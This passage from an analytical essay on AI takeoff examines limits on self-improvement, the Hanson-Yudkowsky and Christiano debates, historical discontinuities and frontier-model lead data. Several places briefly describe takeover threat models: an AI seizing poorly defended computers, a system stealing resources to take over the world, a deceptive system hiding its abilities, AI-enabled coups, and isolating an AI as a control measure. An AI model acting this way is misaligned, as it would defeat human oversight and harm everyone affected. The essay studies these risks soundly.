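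This also limits what estimates of the return to research can show. In Jones's equation, r above 1 leads to a singularity because the same power law applies at every level of ability. In a real research programme, returns could be high for several years and then fall, or start low and rise after a discovery. Burtsev adds that money and people can produce rapid progress while the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, and that strong feedback may at first be too slow to notice.

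Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. At that level, a one percent rise in ability speeds up progress by more than one percent. He would also look at whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far generation times can shrink. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

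## Can knowledge and ability grow from a single starting point?

People who expect an explosion "from a single point" usually mean that it would start either from a small program that holds everything the explosion needs or in one physical place, such as a laboratory. A finite-time singularity, by contrast, is a point in time. An explosion could have one of these starting points without the other. A small program could copy itself across the world soon after it began to improve, and an enormous program, trained on much of the text on the internet, could run in one building.

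Researchers call the small program a seed AI. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, uses "recursive self-improvement" more strictly than Ord does. For him, a system has to improve its ability to improve itself, so buying more memory of the same kind doesn't count. A seed could search for improvements by brute force, checking every program up to some length and keeping any it could prove to be better. In theory this finds the best program, but each additional bit of length doubles the number of candidates. Without brute force, the seed needs enough scientific skill to design and test its own replacement.

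Self-improvement can also stop almost at once. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimiser, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. Applied to its own code, it might become 20 percent faster the first time and 3 percent faster the second, then stop gaining after a few more rounds. Each new version runs faster but uses the same methods to improve code, so there is soon nothing left for it to change.

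Matt Mahoney, who works on data compression, defined a closed form of recursive self-improvement (RSI) on SL4, a mailing list about the singularity. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked for a simulation in which agents improve themselves without anyone outside choosing the winners or telling them how to improve. In a later exchange, preserved in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), he proposed that true self-improvement uses no external information that was unavailable at the start. By this standard, a computer that helps to design faster computers qualifies. The standard excludes human education, economic development and machine learning, which developers use to make all of today's leading AI models.

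### How much a closed program can add

The algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the program would have to contain essentially the whole record.

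Now take a program p that receives no input and uses no random numbers. Anyone who has p and knows how many steps it has run can reproduce everything in its memory by running it again. After t steps, therefore,

K(memory) ≤ length of p + log₂ t + a small overhead

where K stands for algorithmic complexity and log₂ t is roughly the number of binary digits needed to write down t. Suppose that the seed is a million bits long and runs at a billion billion steps per second for the present age of the universe. It completes about 4 × 10³⁵ steps, a number with 119 binary digits. In all that time, the complexity of its memory can rise by little more than the information in fifteen typed characters.

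According to Yampolskiy, Mahoney proved a similar limit for a chain of programs in which each writes the next. The complexity of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n, since the first program and the number n are enough to rebuild it. Yampolskiy concludes that such a chain could gain very little knowledge in practice.

A different limit applies to knowledge of the outside world. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data that a program has received about it, and Y anything that the program computes from X. The data-processing inequality, in the form given by Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, is:

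I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, if someone tosses eight coins and tells a program only how three of them landed, the program has three bits of information about the coins. However long it calculates, its chance of naming all eight correctly stays at 1 in 32.

The coins also show why the two limits differ. If the closed program had a random number generator, its memory could become arbitrarily complex, because algorithmic complexity includes noise as well as knowledge. Its guesses about the coins would be no better.

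Neither limit shows that people have already extracted everything in their data. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of Mars for years, and after his death Johannes Kepler used the records to work out that the planet moves in an ellipse. Kepler's calculations added no information about Mars, in the technical sense, but nobody knew the shape of the orbit before he made them. A machine with a large library could make many discoveries of this kind before it needed a new observation.

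### Two attempts to rule out an explosion

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, turned the dependence on data into an argument against Bostrom. He treats intelligence as, in part, the ability to predict, and models a predictor that follows Bayes' rule. Such a predictor starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis, and revises these probabilities as data arrive. It can improve in four ways:

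- It can calculate the revisions more accurately, until they are exact.
- It can calculate them faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could have a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one, because the prior is whatever it believes before learning anything.
- It can collect better data, which requires contact with the world.

Bostrom calls resistance to improvement "recalcitrance." It becomes infinite at the limits of accuracy and speed, and Benthall considers it infinite for the prior from the start. Only data has no fixed limit, and how hard it is to collect depends on the system's surroundings. Benthall concludes that a system can't improve its predictions much by rewriting its own code. He recommends that people worried about AI turn to policy on data access and storage.

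Benthall is right about the role of data. But the fact that improvement becomes impossible at a limit doesn't show how far away that limit is. Exact calculation with Bayes' rule takes so much computation for most interesting problems that practical systems only approximate it, which leaves room for better approximations. Speed on fixed hardware can also improve a great deal, since the efficiency gains that Epoch measured in image recognition amount to about ten-thousandfold over a decade. Benthall says that his argument isn't decisive.

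Yampolskiy offers a shorter proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible, but it depends on equating what a system can do now with what it could do after more work. Suppose a program can't solve some problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. By the same reasoning, nobody could learn Greek, since anyone who ends up reading it must have been able to read it from the beginning.

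He also suggests that a system may be too complex to understand itself, much as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. This would stop a seed from improving itself if it had to understand its whole design first. Machine learning has made the obstacle look less serious, because developers routinely improve neural networks they only partly understand.

### Why ability isn't description length

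*Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay on the use of complexity as an argument against self-improving minds, warns that the mathematical term means only the length of the shortest program that produces something, not the intricacy that the everyday word suggests. A short program can take an enormous amount of computation to run. For example, the product of two 300-digit primes determines both primes, and a program of a few lines would find them by trying every possible divisor. Given the product, the two primes therefore have almost no additional complexity. Yet the program would not finish within the lifetime of the universe, and some widely used encryption depends on nobody having a fast enough method for factoring such products.

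The complexity limit does not account for this time. A comment on the LessWrong post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* illustrates this with a universal program, which can imitate any other program given its description. The universal program is short and never gets more complex. In a sense it can already do whatever any future machine will do, but the machine itself, once built, may run far faster than the imitation. A seed that found a faster way to do the same work would improve without becoming more complex.

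AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows how much difference this can make. Like the Go program AlphaGo Zero, it began with the rules of a game and no examples of human play. Its neural network judged positions and suggested moves, and a search used those suggestions to look ahead. The program then adjusted the network to better match the search's findings and the game's final result, which in turn improved later searches. According to Finzi and colleagues, a short description of the rules and the learning method led to superhuman play after thousands of hours on specialised chips.

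The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so an observer with unlimited computing power could deduce from them everything that AlphaZero learned. In practice, nobody could calculate all the consequences of the rules. Training gave AlphaZero's network megabytes of useful knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces that isn't visible in the rules, and the program could apply this knowledge within seconds.

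### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes the cost of computing into account. They imagine an observer who wants to describe some data as briefly as possible, using a program that must finish within a fixed time. The complete description has two parts: the program, and the corrections needed wherever its predictions are wrong. In their notation, the observer picks the program P that minimises

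length of P + expected value of log₂ (1 / P(X))

where P(X) is the probability that the program gives to the data X. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, short for "epistemic complexity". It measures the structure that this observer can learn. The corrections measure what still looks random.

A repeating pattern has little epiplexity and needs no corrections, since a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Coin tosses also have almost no epiplexity, but they need many corrections. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret key into a long string. If cryptographers are right about how hard that string is to predict, it gets the same scores as the coin tosses. By the older measures, the string contains no more information than the key and the generator. But an observer with limited computing power sees nearly pure noise, so for that observer, computation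 has created something new.

The more important question is whether computation can also create structure, since noise of this kind isn't useful. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one. They ran three of these rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

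| Rule | How training went | What the models found |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fast, then nothing left to learn | Little structure, little noise |
| 30 | No progress | Almost all noise |
| 54 | Slow progress that continued with more computing | Much structure, some noise |

The three rules are equally short and took the same amount of computing to run, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. A closed program can therefore generate material from which an observer learns a great deal, although most of its output may be trivial or useless.

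A predictor can even end up with more structure than the process that made its data. Finzi and colleagues cite an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A mystery writer can choose the culprit first and then invent the clues, but a reader has to reason backwards from the clues to predict the culprit's name. In one of their experiments, a model learned to predict the result of a cellular automaton with some of the starting cells hidden, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

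The researchers estimate epiplexity from the training of particular neural networks, so a different learner might find more or less structure in the same data. They prove that it can grow without bound, but only logarithmically, far slower than the growth they measure in natural data. It also counts all structure, useful or not. The work supports the claim that closed computation can produce real skill, but it doesn't show that a chain of self-improving programs would keep producing more.

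### What a machine can work out and what it must observe

AlphaZero needed no outside data because the rules of chess define the game completely and a computer can check who has won. Mathematics is similar, since a program can check each step of a formal proof. A computer can also measure the speed of software by running it. In such fields, a machine can generate its own problems and learn from its own attempts.

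Ability can reach a ceiling. Yampolskiy notes that researchers have solved checkers, so a perfect player can't improve. Mathematicians have also proved that no general method can solve some problems, however intelligent the solver.

Other questions depend on facts that can't be derived from definitions. A machine that knew only mathematics couldn't work out the mass of an electron or the wording of a law passed yesterday. With good theories, it could predict the effects of many new drugs, but physicists and chemists built those theories on measurements. An exact simulation of a human body is also far beyond any computer, so trials would still be necessary to check whether a prediction had left out something important. A more intelligent machine could run fewer trials by choosing more informative ones and learning more from each, but it would still need some.

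AI research is partly like chess, because some of its questions can be answered without new facts about the outside world. To find out whether a new training method reaches the same test score with half the computation, for example, a system can run an experiment inside its own data centre. The experiment takes time and chips, but the answer follows from the code and the stored data. The software loop therefore depends less on fresh observations than medicine or chemistry would.

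However, the test score has to measure something outside the system. Someone wrote the test questions, and the stored text describes the world as it was when people collected it. A system could improve by these standards for a long time while getting worse at what people currently need, and it couldn't detect this without information from outside.

### The brain in a vat

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, rejects the closed seed for a different reason. His paper *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) criticises Chalmers from the standpoint of embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on a body acting in its surroundings. Heylighen argues that intelligence arises from a constant, rich exchange between the senses, the muscles and the world, so a closed system like the philosophers' brain in a vat can't develop it. He thinks superhuman intelligence can only emerge in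 a distributed form, and expects it to come from a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the Global Brain.

The argument works well against a sealed program that is supposed to learn about the world by thinking, but no leading developer builds such a program. A modern language model starts with text in which billions of people have recorded what they saw, tried and got wrong. After training, it can search the internet, run code and read the error messages, and its users tell it when an answer fails. If a laboratory connects it to instruments, it can request a measurement and receive the result. Its contact with the physical world is still poorer than a child's, and much of it passes through people.

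Language models are also evidence against the strongest version of Heylighen's premise. They learned to write working programs and solve difficult mathematical problems mainly from text, without a body. A supporter of embodied cognition could reasonably reply that the people who wrote the text had bodies, and that the models depend on their experience. But this would mean that a machine can gain from bodily experience indirectly, through what people write.

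Heylighen's conclusion about place doesn't follow from his premise either, because a system can gather information from everywhere and still improve in one location. Astronomers often combine signals from telescopes on several continents in a single computer to produce an image of the sky. Similarly, an AI company could collect data from millions of users and use it to improve one model in one data centre. The gain in ability would belong to whoever held the model. Heylighen would be right about the outcome if no part of the network could improve much without matching improvements elsewhere, which depends on how quickly competing projects learn from one another.

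The dependence on outside information could also matter for safety. Yampolskiy asks whether a self-improving system could run in isolation, and suggests that if it couldn't, people might control how fast it improves by controlling its access to information. This would be a weak safeguard, as the examples of chess and mathematics show, because an isolated system could still get better at anything it could check for itself, even if it couldn't learn new facts about the world.

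### Can growth concentrate in one place?

A network of exchanges might seem to guarantee that growth spreads out evenly. The mathematics of heat provides a counterexample. Suppose that a chemical reaction in a container releases heat and speeds up as the temperature rises. If u is the temperature at some place, then

rate of change of u = spreading + uᵖ

The spreading term moves heat from hot places to cooler ones. The source term uᵖ is the heat the reaction produces, and any power p above 1 makes hot places heat up disproportionately fast. Lenz, Schmidt and Zimmermann (2021), in *Blow-up of nonnegative solutions of an abstract semilinear heat equation*, describe the result as a competition between these two effects.

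The Japanese mathematician Hiroshi Fujita studied this competition in 1966, for a space without walls. He found that if the power p is below 1 + 2/N, where N is the number of dimensions, the temperature becomes infinite in a finite time however faint the first warm spot is. If p is above that threshold, a faint enough spot fades away. Later work showed that the temperature also becomes infinite when p equals the threshold. The threshold is 3 on a line and 5/3 in three-dimensional space. With a source of u² in three dimensions, a strong spot can explode, but a sufficiently weak one cools down because the heat can escape in so many directions.

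Fred Weissler and other mathematicians have proved that an explosion can also happen at a single point. *Blow-up for weakly superlinear heat equations and blow-up controllability* (Le Balc'h and Souplet, 2026) reviews the standard case, a ball whose surface stays at zero and whose temperature starts out symmetrical and highest in the middle. If the source is uᵖ and the temperature becomes infinite, at that moment it is still finite everywhere except the centre.

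The outcome changes if the source grows only slightly faster than u. The table applies to the same ball when the temperature becomes infinite.

| Heat source | Where the temperature becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| u × (log u)ᵖ, with p between 1 and 2 | Everywhere inside |
| u × (log u)² | At least in a whole region |
| u × (log u)ᵖ, with p above 2 | Only at the centre |
| uᵖ, with p above 1 | Only at the centre |

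Weaker sources affect more of the ball because a strong source does most of its heating at the very end, too late for the heat to spread. A rough calculation illustrates this. One hundredth of a time unit before the end, a source of u² has raised the peak to about 100, while a source of u × (log u)^1.5 has raised it to about e^40,000. Only about e^−25 of the peak's heat can spread over a distance of 1 in the time left, which adds about a billionth of a degree in the first case and an enormous amount in the second.

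Le Balc'h and Souplet's new results cover reactions that occur in only one part of the container. When p is between 1 and 2 in the logarithmic source, the temperature still becomes infinite everywhere inside the container, even where no reaction occurs.

This is an analogy, and knowledge differs from heat in important ways. A hot spot cools as heat flows out of it, but a laboratory that publishes an idea still has it. Ideas also don't spread evenly in all directions, because they travel through papers, products, employees and theft. The heat equation shows only that explosive growth at one point is mathematically possible, even when everything is connected. Whether AI research would behave this way depends on how fast a leader's advantage grows and how fast others can copy it.

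### Matter, energy and the speed of light

No real place can hold an infinite amount of anything. Physicists have calculated how much information fits into a finite region, and Yampolskiy concludes from work of this kind that the available matter sets an upper limit on intelligence. According to the bound named after Jacob Bekenstein, a sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

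where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter within a radius of one metre, this comes to about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits. An AI model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so the limit exceeds it by thirty factors of ten. Practical computers will run into other limits long before this one.

The speed of light makes it attractive to keep a fast system compact. A signal needs at least 0.13 seconds to reach the opposite side of the Earth and return. For a machine that thought a million times faster than a person, a speed Yudkowsky considered physically possible, this delay would be equivalent to a person waiting a day and a half. Across a hall 100 metres wide, the round trip would be equivalent to less than a second. Parts that constantly exchange results benefit from being close together, but separate copies can work far apart.

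Over longer periods, the speed of light prevents endless exponential growth from one origin. A system spreading outwards can't reach matter farther away than light has travelled since it started. If the density of matter is constant, doubling the time gives the system at most eight times as much. Even starting from a single atom, a system that doubled its matter every year would within 270 years need more atoms than the observable universe contains. An explosion that starts at one point must therefore either slow down or come from doing more with the same matter.

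A single site would depend on outside supplies. A data centre draws electricity from a grid, receives chips from factories on other continents and runs models trained on data from all over the world. A system with the same computers but no outside input could become superhuman at chess or formal proofs, but it could not learn any facts about the world beyond those its code and stored data implied. A single starting point is coherent only as an open system, in which ability concentrates in one place while data, energy and hardware keep arriving from outside.

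## Would one project pull ahead, or would many advance together?

An AI project could outgrow the rest of the world only if it improved faster than its rivals could copy its advances. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts and a transcript of the 2011 debate. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself very quickly.

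### Deep insights or thousands of small ones

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, sometimes in a loop, as when better lathes lead to better drills, which lead to better lathes. UberTool has found a set of tools that improve one another unusually fast. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that such loops usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

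The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later, he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have had such a long head start on such a powerful technology, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that good tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ideas, and that these insights usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small AI team should be an exception.

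Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A computer mouse makes an engineer's work easier, but it doesn't change the engineer's brain. An AI system that rewrote its own code would improve the thing making the improvements. He also expected a few deep insights into intelligence to matter more than many small ones. And a sufficiently capable system would have little need to trade with anyone, since it could invent its own tools and eventually its own means of manufacturing. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the rise he expected as taking a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting. His precedent was the human brain, which let humans dominate the other primates without trading with them.

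To work out how far ahead a winner might get, Hanson imagined several companies developing the next lawnmower or mobile phone. The best product will be far ahead of the others if the companies have unequal resources, if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. The gap will be smaller if the companies buy parts from one another, follow shared standards or can find out what their competitors are doing. Yudkowsky accepted all these factors and added others, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work and whether a competitor can keep others from using a resource. Many people can use a good design at once, but an AI system that seized poorly defended computers across the internet could then defend them against other AI systems.

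They disagreed about which factors would matter most. Hanson noted that the form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated all trace of any other, while the inventors of farming and industry gained much smaller advantages. Britain industrialised first, for example, but never came close to producing more than the rest of the world combined. He attributed the difference mainly to information having become much easier to copy.

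In the 2011 debate at Jane Street Capital, Yudkowsky defended the claim that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Hanson wrote afterwards that the key issue was the size and power of the undiscovered insights into thinking in general. A single insight that made AI a thousand times better would favour whoever found it. A thousand insights that each improved AI by 0.7 percent would compound to about the same gain, but rivals would find or copy many of them.

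Hanson returned to the subject in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes at length in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In Hanson's scenario, a small team with tiny resources by world standards discovers a powerful new design for AI software. Within days to months, its system is better than everyone else combined at stealing resources or at making itself more intelligent, and it takes over the world. Hanson thought this resembled the plot of a super-villain comic book.

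Hanson gave fifteen objections. He wrote that in sixty years of AI research, a system's overall design had made only a modest difference to its performance, and progress in algorithms had seemed to depend on progress in hardware. He also argued that brains, cities and economies all rely more on a mass of useful detail than on a clever plan. In his view, humans overtook other primates mainly by sharing culture, which didn't require a very different brain, and most progress in research doesn't come from a few geniuses. A reader complained that the studies Hanson cites support these claims much less strongly than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

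The objection about culture could also count against Hanson. If humans gained their advantage by sharing what they learned, a project running a million copies of an AI system could gain the same advantage over its rivals, because the copies could share everything they learned with one another while keeping it from outsiders.

### Would a slightly worse AI come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later became the best-known defender of gradual progress. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying to build extremely capable AI, someone will therefore build a slightly less capable version first. That version would already transform the economy and military power, so the later system would arrive in a world full of AI nearly as good as itself. By the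 same reasoning, he argued that there will be AI that is mediocre at improving AI before there is any that is great at it.

His "slow" takeoff would still be very fast by historical standards. Astral Codex Ten reports his prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19 percent a year, while output was doubling roughly every 25 years when he made the prediction. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

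Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this online in 2021. Christiano expected early warning to appear in the economic statistics. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky replied that people may not know which measure to watch, so steady progress could still look sudden, as in the model that Sandberg based on his suggestion. The warning might also never appear if regulation kept mediocre AI out of the economy, or if a deceptive system hid its abilities until it was ready to use them.

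Yudkowsky again cited chimpanzees and humans as a case in which a modest change in brains had enormous effects. Christiano answered that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so it could easily have left large improvements unused. AI companies are looking for those improvements, and should find each one soon after it becomes possible. This is a good reply where many well-funded teams are pursuing the same goal, but it is weaker for an approach that most of them have dismissed, because a single team could make several advances before anyone else tried to follow.

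Yudkowsky cited other precedents, including Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and AlphaGo, the Go program that was far better than its predecessors. Christiano added ships, computers and chess programs, which had all improved steadily. There are so many inventions that either side could go on finding examples.

### How often does technology jump?

*Discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, tried to count sudden jumps in progress systematically across 38 trends from 21 case studies. It extended each trend forward and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate had arrived all at once. It called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large.

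| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one jump of 10 years or more | 20 of 38 |
| Trends with at least one jump of 100 years or more | 15 of 38 |
| Jumps of 10 years or more | 88 |
| Jumps of 100 years or more | 39 |
| Separate events that caused the 88 jumps | 63 |
| Events with a large jump that clearly broke the earlier trend | 10 |

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, adds five events that clearly broke a trend by 10 to 100 years. AI Impacts calculated that one of the large jumps, the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, was worth 2,085 years of earlier progress in how fast a short message could cross the ocean.

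AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figures overstate how common jumps are. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Even at that lower rate, jumps seem too common to rule one out in AI.

But a jump on one measure can matter much less than its size suggests. The 1858 cable failed after about three weeks. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells about six times higher than any earlier weapon, but the German army gained little from it. Breaking a record that few people are competing over is probably easier than making a similar leap in something as valuable as general intelligence. AI Impacts also examined AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the boom in neural networks in 2012, but didn't include it among the ten events.

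None of these jumps gave its maker control of the world. The atomic bomb came closest, but the American monopoly lasted only four years, and spies helped the Soviet Union copy the design. This supports Hanson's point about leaks, although a four-year lead could matter far more in a field where the leader's advantage compounds.

### What deep learning has changed

Neither side predicted AI as it has developed since 2012. Yudkowsky was closer on generality, since a single type of neural network, the transformer, can handle translation, programming and mathematics. In 2008, Hanson wrote admiringly of Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. Language models have learned far more of this knowledge from text. Hanson also expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains running on computers, which Astral Codex Ten calls less likely now that machine learning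 has progressed much faster than brain scanning.

Hanson was closer to right about resources and the spread of ideas. The leading models come from companies with enormous computing budgets, and weaker versions were in public use for years before the current ones. The most important single insight, the transformer design, also spread beyond its inventors. Researchers at Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models, which soon overtook Google's. The engineer J. Storrs Hall, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, expected the first successes to attract money and talent, which would produce more successes. That loop has been very visible since, and it speeds up the whole field.

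The "mass of capable detail" that Hanson considered so important exists, but it is no longer held mainly by a community of toolmakers. Much of it is in the weights of each model, which its developer can keep secret. For most of these years, people did nearly all of the research, so the record provides little evidence for or against Yudkowsky's main claim, which is about what happens once AI systems do the research themselves.

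### What a four-month lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on the shape of the growth curve. Suppose two projects follow the same curve, one four months behind the other. If ability doubles every six months, the leader is always 2^(4/6), or about 1.6, times as capable as the follower.

Now suppose ability follows a hyperbola and equals 1 divided by the number of months left until the curve becomes infinite. With 12 months left, the leader's ability is 1/12 and the follower's is 1/16, a ratio of 1.33. With one month left, the leader's ability is 1 and the follower's is 1/5, a ratio of 5.

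| Time left for the leader | Lead on the hyperbola | Lead with steady doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.33 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.67 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 months | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 month | 5 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 days | 41 times | 1.6 times |

With 12 months left, the leader's next doubling takes six months on either curve, but the gap between the projects looks smaller on the hyperbola. Judging the danger of a local takeoff by the current gap would lead to the wrong conclusion.

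Suppose the leader has five equal followers, each four months behind. On the hyperbola, the leader becomes more capable than all five combined when one month is left. With steady six-month doublings, it never matches even two of them combined. These comparisons add the followers' abilities together, which makes sense if ability means the number of AI researchers a project can run.

Both curves are smooth, so one project could outgrow the rest of the world even if Christiano is right that a slightly worse version always comes first. The slightly worse version might be the leader's own model from a few months earlier.

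Real growth would stop following the hyperbola before it became infinite, but the lead could already be large by then. If ability settled into doubling every month, a project with a four-month lead would be 16 times as capable as its follower. If both projects eventually reached the same ceiling, the follower would reach it four months after the leader, unless the leader had used that time to stop the follower.

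The calculation also assumes that the lag stays at four months. Copying would shorten it, and it would lengthen if the leader had more computing hardware. In the equation for automated research, with λ at 0.6, a project with twice as many chips improves its software about 1.5 times as fast from the same starting point. A leader with that advantage would improve faster as well as having started earlier.

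### How close is the race now?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for each AI model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the longest lead since then was a little over three months, by OpenAI's o1. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the middle of 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

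These figures are for models, so a company replacing its own leading model counts as a change of lead. But the lead has also moved between companies. In less than four months, it went from Google's Gemini 3 Pro to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, back to Google with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Over that time, the scores in Epoch AI's table rose from 153.5 to 157.7, but each model's uncertainty range is about ten points wide. Some of the 17 changes may therefore reflect measurement error, which makes the race look even closer.

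The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found that they trailed by four months on average, or 8 points on the index, from January to May 2026. It compares those 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure may understate how far behind the open models are.

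The race is less open between countries. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

This record is evidence against the idea that whoever makes a breakthrough in AI automatically keeps the lead. But it covers a period of roughly steady growth on the index, when a short lag leaves a project only slightly behind, and it depends on conditions that could change.

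Secrecy could help one project pull ahead. Rivals learn from published papers, from employees who change jobs and from using each other's products. Companies could publish less, and if AI systems made most of the discoveries inside a company, fewer people would know enough to take the important ones to a competitor.

Computing hardware could also become more concentrated. Companies can stay close to one another while they can all buy chips, but a leader with much higher revenue could outbid the rest. If AI did the research, a company's chips would also determine how many researchers it had.

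Companies could also use their best models internally for longer before releasing them. A public index can only rank systems that someone has tested. Epoch AI's table already lists one system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, as unreleased and without a score. When progress is slow, holding a model back for three months puts rivals at little disadvantage. If ability doubled every month, the same delay would hide an eightfold improvement, and the developer would have a better research tool than anyone else during those three months.

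### Who would hold power?

The answer also depends on which parts of the economy an explosion needs. Forethought distinguishes three types. A software intelligence explosion requires only better algorithms. An "AI-technology" explosion also requires AI to design better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion requires AI and robots to build more chip factories as well.

| | Software | AI-technology | Full-stack |
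|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of delay | Training models: about 3 months | Putting new designs into factories and making the chips: many months | Building factories: years |
| Chance that progress accelerates | about 50% | about 75% | about 90% |
| Room for growth | 12 factors of ten | 18 factors of ten | 23 factors of ten |
| Who controls it | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | The same owners, with influence for chip suppliers | The same groups and much of heavy industry |
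| Countries most involved | United States | Also Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Also China, the Gulf states and many others |

The room for growth is in effective compute, which includes more computing power and more efficient software. Forethought calls its numbers very rough, and the probabilities exclude regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

Power is most concentrated in the software case because a company can run the whole loop with chips it already has, without relying on suppliers or foreign governments. Forethought thinks power could end up with one country or even one company, whose leaders might then use AI to carry out a coup. In the full-stack case, the leading project would have to keep buying minerals, machines and electricity from others, a dependence that Hanson expected to hold every project back. Forethought suggests that authoritarian countries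 might do comparatively well in this case because they can build quickly and may be able to save more of their income.

Power may not be widely shared even when AI projects depend on many suppliers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. An AI-technology explosion could give a handful of companies enormous bargaining power over everyone else.

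Whether a leader stays ahead also depends on whether software progress slows before industrial growth speeds up. Forethought describes a "bumpy" scenario in which software improves about a thousandfold, then slows, and further progress has to wait for chips and factories. Rivals would then have time to catch up. In its "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI shortens delays in chip design and construction, so fast industrial growth begins before software progress has noticeably slowed. A company that led in software could then lead in industry too.

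### An explosion with no single source

Yudkowsky and Hanson mostly compared one self-improving project with the rest of the world. Burtsev shows that the feedback could instead run through the whole field. His reproduction number counts the further gains that each gain leads to. He extends it to several organisations with a matrix, a grid of numbers showing how strongly each organisation's gains help itself and each of the others. The whole network amplifies its own progress if the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which gains eventually multiply in each round, is above 1.

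Suppose each improvement at one of three laboratories leads to 0.6 further improvements there and 0.25 at each of the other two. Without sharing, the effect of an improvement would shrink to 0.6^10, or about 0.006, of its original size after ten rounds. With sharing, if each laboratory makes one improvement in a round, each makes 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1 in the next. After ten rounds, the effect has grown to 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times its original size. The field as a whole is therefore above the threshold for growth, although no laboratory is above it alone.

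Burtsev also simulated three ways of organising AI research. He placed human-level AI halfway to the model's ceiling and superintelligence at 80 percent.

| Scenario | Research effort | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories that share little | Normal | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open field with strong sharing | 20% lower | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition with limited sharing | 20% higher | 9.0 | 4.5 |

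He chose these settings to illustrate the mechanism, so the years are not forecasts. But the comparison shows how sharing could shorten the final stage even when the field puts in less effort. Openness keeps competitors closer together and can also make all of them faster. Spreading knowledge widely to prevent a local takeoff might therefore cause a distributed one.

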